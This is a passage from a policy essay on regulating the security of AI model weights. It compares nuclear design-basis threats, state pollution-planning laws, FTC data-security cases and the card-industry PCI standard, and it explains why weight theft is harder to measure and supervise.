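Governments usually turn that evaluation into a *design basis threat*, a description of the attackers a site must be able to defeat, including their numbers, weapons, skills and help from insiders. It serves the same purpose as the EU Code's Security Goal, but a government writes it and the site's operator has to meet it. Operators may still influence it. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office reported that staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian plants in the United States, had removed some weapons from a draft after the industry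 objected. The office thought the process made it appear that the industry had influenced the threat assessment.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) supplies the detail that the treaty lacks. The fifth revision of its non-binding recommendations, published in 2011, advises states to keep the most dangerous material in an inner area within a guarded outer one, to watch anyone who enters the inner area, and to test the guards with mock attacks. A state may also invite the IAEA to send a team of foreign experts to compare its security arrangements with the treaty and the recommendations. The team's report stays confidential unless the state publishes it.

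The IAEA's recommendations are advisory, but US export rules require countries that receive American nuclear material to protect it at least as well as the IAEA recommends. The AI Diffusion Rule would have similarly made security a condition of receiving advanced chips and model weights. In 2014, 35 states also pledged to meet the intent of the IAEA recommendations and to host peer reviews.

The result is a partial common measure. A tribunal could ask whether a state had an inner area, armed guards or a recent review, and hold it to account if it did not. It could not easily compare the threats that two states had chosen to plan for, because these are generally secret and may differ for good reasons. A country with an active insurgency, for example, should plan for more attackers than a peaceful one. The EU Code goes further than the nuclear treaty here, since it sets a minimum attacker for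 everyone to plan for.

A site's written requirements can call for defense against a demanding threat while its actual protection is poor. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences of the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee and reached the outer wall of a building that stores highly enriched uranium. Guards responded slowly to the alarms, and a camera that should have shown the intruders had been broken for months. A foreign government that had read only the plant's security requirements would have thought the uranium very safe.

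### Factories that planned their own pollution cuts

In the late 1980s and 1990s, American states began requiring factories to write plans for using or releasing fewer toxic chemicals. The Massachusetts law, which Coglianese and Lazer describe, requires a plant that uses large quantities of toxic chemicals to trace each one through its processes, write a plan to reduce its use, and have a state-authorised planner certify the plan. The plant does not have to carry out the plan, and the public cannot read it.

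These laws appear to have worked, though they sound weaker than California's SB 53, which requires a developer to publish its framework and follow it. Fourteen states adopted them in the 1990s. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) followed just over 31,000 factories and compared changes at plants subject to the laws with changes at plants elsewhere. A nationwide trend, such as cleaner machinery, would have affected both groups and so should not distort the comparison. Plants subject to the laws cut their toxic releases by more pounds and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source.

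The design cannot rule out every other explanation. States that passed the laws may also have had stricter inspectors or more demanding voters, and the data come from plants' own reports to a national inventory. Compulsion may also be unnecessary. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper on the wider family of pollution prevention programmes, estimated that state programmes reduced the average plant's annual releases by 11 to 15 per cent. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private-Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and the other contributors warn against overstating what such strategies can achieve.

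One likely reason for the improvement is that planning made managers look for savings they had never had reason to seek. Coglianese and Lazer argue that a firm may not search for changes that would benefit both itself and the public, because it expects the search to cost more than it would gain. Once the law requires the search, the firm may adopt what it finds. A developer forced to list every stored copy of its weights might likewise find a forgotten copy and delete it. But while a required search can lead to cheap improvements, it gives a company no reason to adopt an expensive defence that mostly protects other people, and a company that writes its own plan can always leave that defence out.

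Coglianese and Lazer also set out when a duty to plan is the best choice. If the government can measure the harm cheaply, it should regulate the result, such as emissions from a chimney. If firms operate in similar ways and their technology is stable, it can prescribe the technology. The case for a duty to plan is strongest when neither condition holds, provided the regulator can make firms take the public's goals seriously when they plan.

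Weight security meets the first half of that test, because a regulator cannot observe the risk of theft directly. Whether it meets the second half is less clear. Frontier developers' methods change quickly, which favours planning, but they all have much the same basic task of guarding a very large file on servers. The account therefore also supports prescribing the established measures and leaving the newer defences to developers' plans.

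American meat and poultry plants write their own plans for controlling contamination. The Department of Agriculture does not approve these plans in advance, but it reviews the plants' records and may test samples of the meat. A plant that ships contaminated meat can be in violation even if its plan looks good. Massachusetts could not check its confidential, optional plans this way, and neither the state nor the plants ended up with a statement of how much reduction was enough. Bennear's evidence therefore supports self-authored plans as a way to improve average conduct, but not as a benchmark.

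### "Reasonable" data security and a code for card payments

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, polices companies' data security mainly through a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A company that promises encryption and does not encrypt has deceived its customers. A practice is unfair, whatever the company promised, if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

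Companies objected that this standard did not specify how much security they needed. *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015) arose after hackers broke into a hotel group's network three times in 2008 and 2009 and took the card details of more than 600,000 guests. The FTC alleged that the group had stored card numbers in readable text and allowed passwords that were easy to guess. An appeal court held that the statute gave fair notice in a case this serious, even though it did not define adequate security. The court reasoned that the statute called for a comparison of costs and benefits, much like the Hand formula, and that a company hacked more than once should have seen that it might fail the comparison.

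The FTC's next major case showed the limits of that approach. An employee of LabMD, a medical laboratory in Atlanta, had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file with the personal details of about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered the company to adopt a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeal court assumed that the company's carelessness had been unfair but set the order aside, because it held LabMD to an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness" without telling it to stop doing anything in particular. If the FTC later accused LabMD of disobeying, the two sides' experts would disagree about whether some measure was necessary, and the judge would find nothing in the order to settle the matter.

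The two rulings are compatible because *Wyndham* concerned whether past conduct was bad enough to condemn, while *LabMD* concerned what a company must do next. An international tribunal judging a past leak faces the kind of question in *Wyndham* and might manage with a general standard, but a regulator trying to prevent a leak faces the kind in *LabMD*. New York's 2025 text would have let a court order a developer to improve its protection, and under the reasoning in *LabMD* the order would have had to name the improvements.

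The FTC responded by becoming more specific. Its later orders required measures such as staff training, access controls and encryption, with closer scrutiny of the outside assessors. In 2021, after almost two decades of experience with company-written plans, it also rewrote its rule for financial companies outside the banking system. The old rule had mostly required a written security programme suited to the company's size and activities. The new one kept this requirement and prescribed encryption, multi-factor authentication and regular testing.

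Visa, Mastercard and three other card networks issued the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard in 2004, without waiting for a regulator, and set up a council in 2006 to maintain it. The standard has twelve main requirements, broken down into hundreds of specific ones. For instance, a shop must make stored card numbers unreadable and may not keep the security code after a payment goes through. The networks enforce the standard through the banks that process card payments, which can fine a shop or stop processing its payments. The largest merchants undergo a yearly assessment, and small ones mostly fill in a questionnaire.

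This code did become a benchmark. A 2009 Nevada law requires businesses that accept cards to comply with the code, and Wyndham agreed to yearly audits against it in a 2015 settlement with the FTC. Supporters of self-regulation can fairly cite it as a detailed standard that an industry wrote, updated and persuaded governments to use.

But the card networks wrote the rules for merchants, so for merchants the standard was prescribed. When a shop leaks card numbers, the networks and the banks that issue the cards bear part of the fraud losses, so they wanted strict rules, and they had the power to impose them. No similar group has that power over AI developers. Cloud companies that store weights might fill the role, but some of the largest are developers themselves or have invested heavily in one.

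The standard also shows how little a certificate can prove. Target, an American retail chain, passed its assessment in September 2013. About two months later, thieves who had obtained a supplier's password began copying some 40 million card numbers. Visa said in 2009 that no company had ever been found compliant at the time of its breach. That may be true, because investigators can nearly always find some lapse at a large company after a breach. But by that reasoning, no breach could count against the standard itself. If a tribunal accepted the same reasoning for model weights, a host state could blame every leak on the developer's noncompliance and never have to defend the standard it had approved.

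### What makes weights harder

Each of these regimes draws on experience that weight security lacks. A bank forecasts a daily loss that it should exceed on only one day in a hundred, and a supervisor can compare those forecasts with actual results on about 250 trading days a year. If the bank's model is right, losses should exceed the forecast on two or three of those days, and the Basel rules treat ten such days as a sign that the model is faulty. Similarly, card networks see fraud every day, and inspectors can test meat.

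Too few thefts of model weights are known to measure the risk reliably. If ten developers each run a 4 per cent risk every year, the chance of five years without a theft is 0.96⁵⁰, or about 13 per cent. If each runs a 1 per cent risk, the chance is about 61 per cent. Five years without a known theft would therefore favour the 1 per cent estimate but not rule out 4 per cent. Even this limited inference assumes that the risks are independent and that developers detect theft as reliably as nuclear operators, who can weigh their plutonium.

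Developers cannot cancel stolen model weights the way banks cancel and reissue stolen cards. One careless developer can also undo the precautions of the others, whereas a factory that pollutes less benefits its neighbours whatever other factories do. Bennear's good result for the average plant therefore does not apply to model weights.

The biggest difference between these four fields and AI model weights is the threat from states. Of the four, only nuclear security has dealt with that threat openly, partly by dividing responsibility for it. A US rule dating from the 1960s exempts owners of nuclear power plants from designing against attacks by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government. Owners plan for terrorists and insiders, and the armed forces handle hostile states. No government has publicly divided responsibility for weights in this way, although a foreign intelligence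 service is more likely to steal a frontier model than reactor fuel. If a state told its developers that they need not plan for such services, it would have to provide that defence itself, and a tribunal could ask whether it had. If it tells them nothing, developers can leave the strongest attackers out of their standards while their government assumes they are included.

The small number of frontier developers makes statistics nearly useless, since a spread calculated from five firms changes whenever one of them does. But it also makes close supervision practical. A government that could not have designed a plan for each of 31,000 factories can send engineers to a dozen AI companies, which weakens the usual reason for leaving the details to the firms. The regulator could also borrow the Basel Committee's method and give every developer the same written attack scenario, for example a bribed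 administrator with two months and a working password. Each developer would have to show how far the attacker would get and when someone would notice. Different answers might reflect better defences or only greater optimism, so the regulator would have to visit the developers to tell which, as the Committee did with six of its banks.
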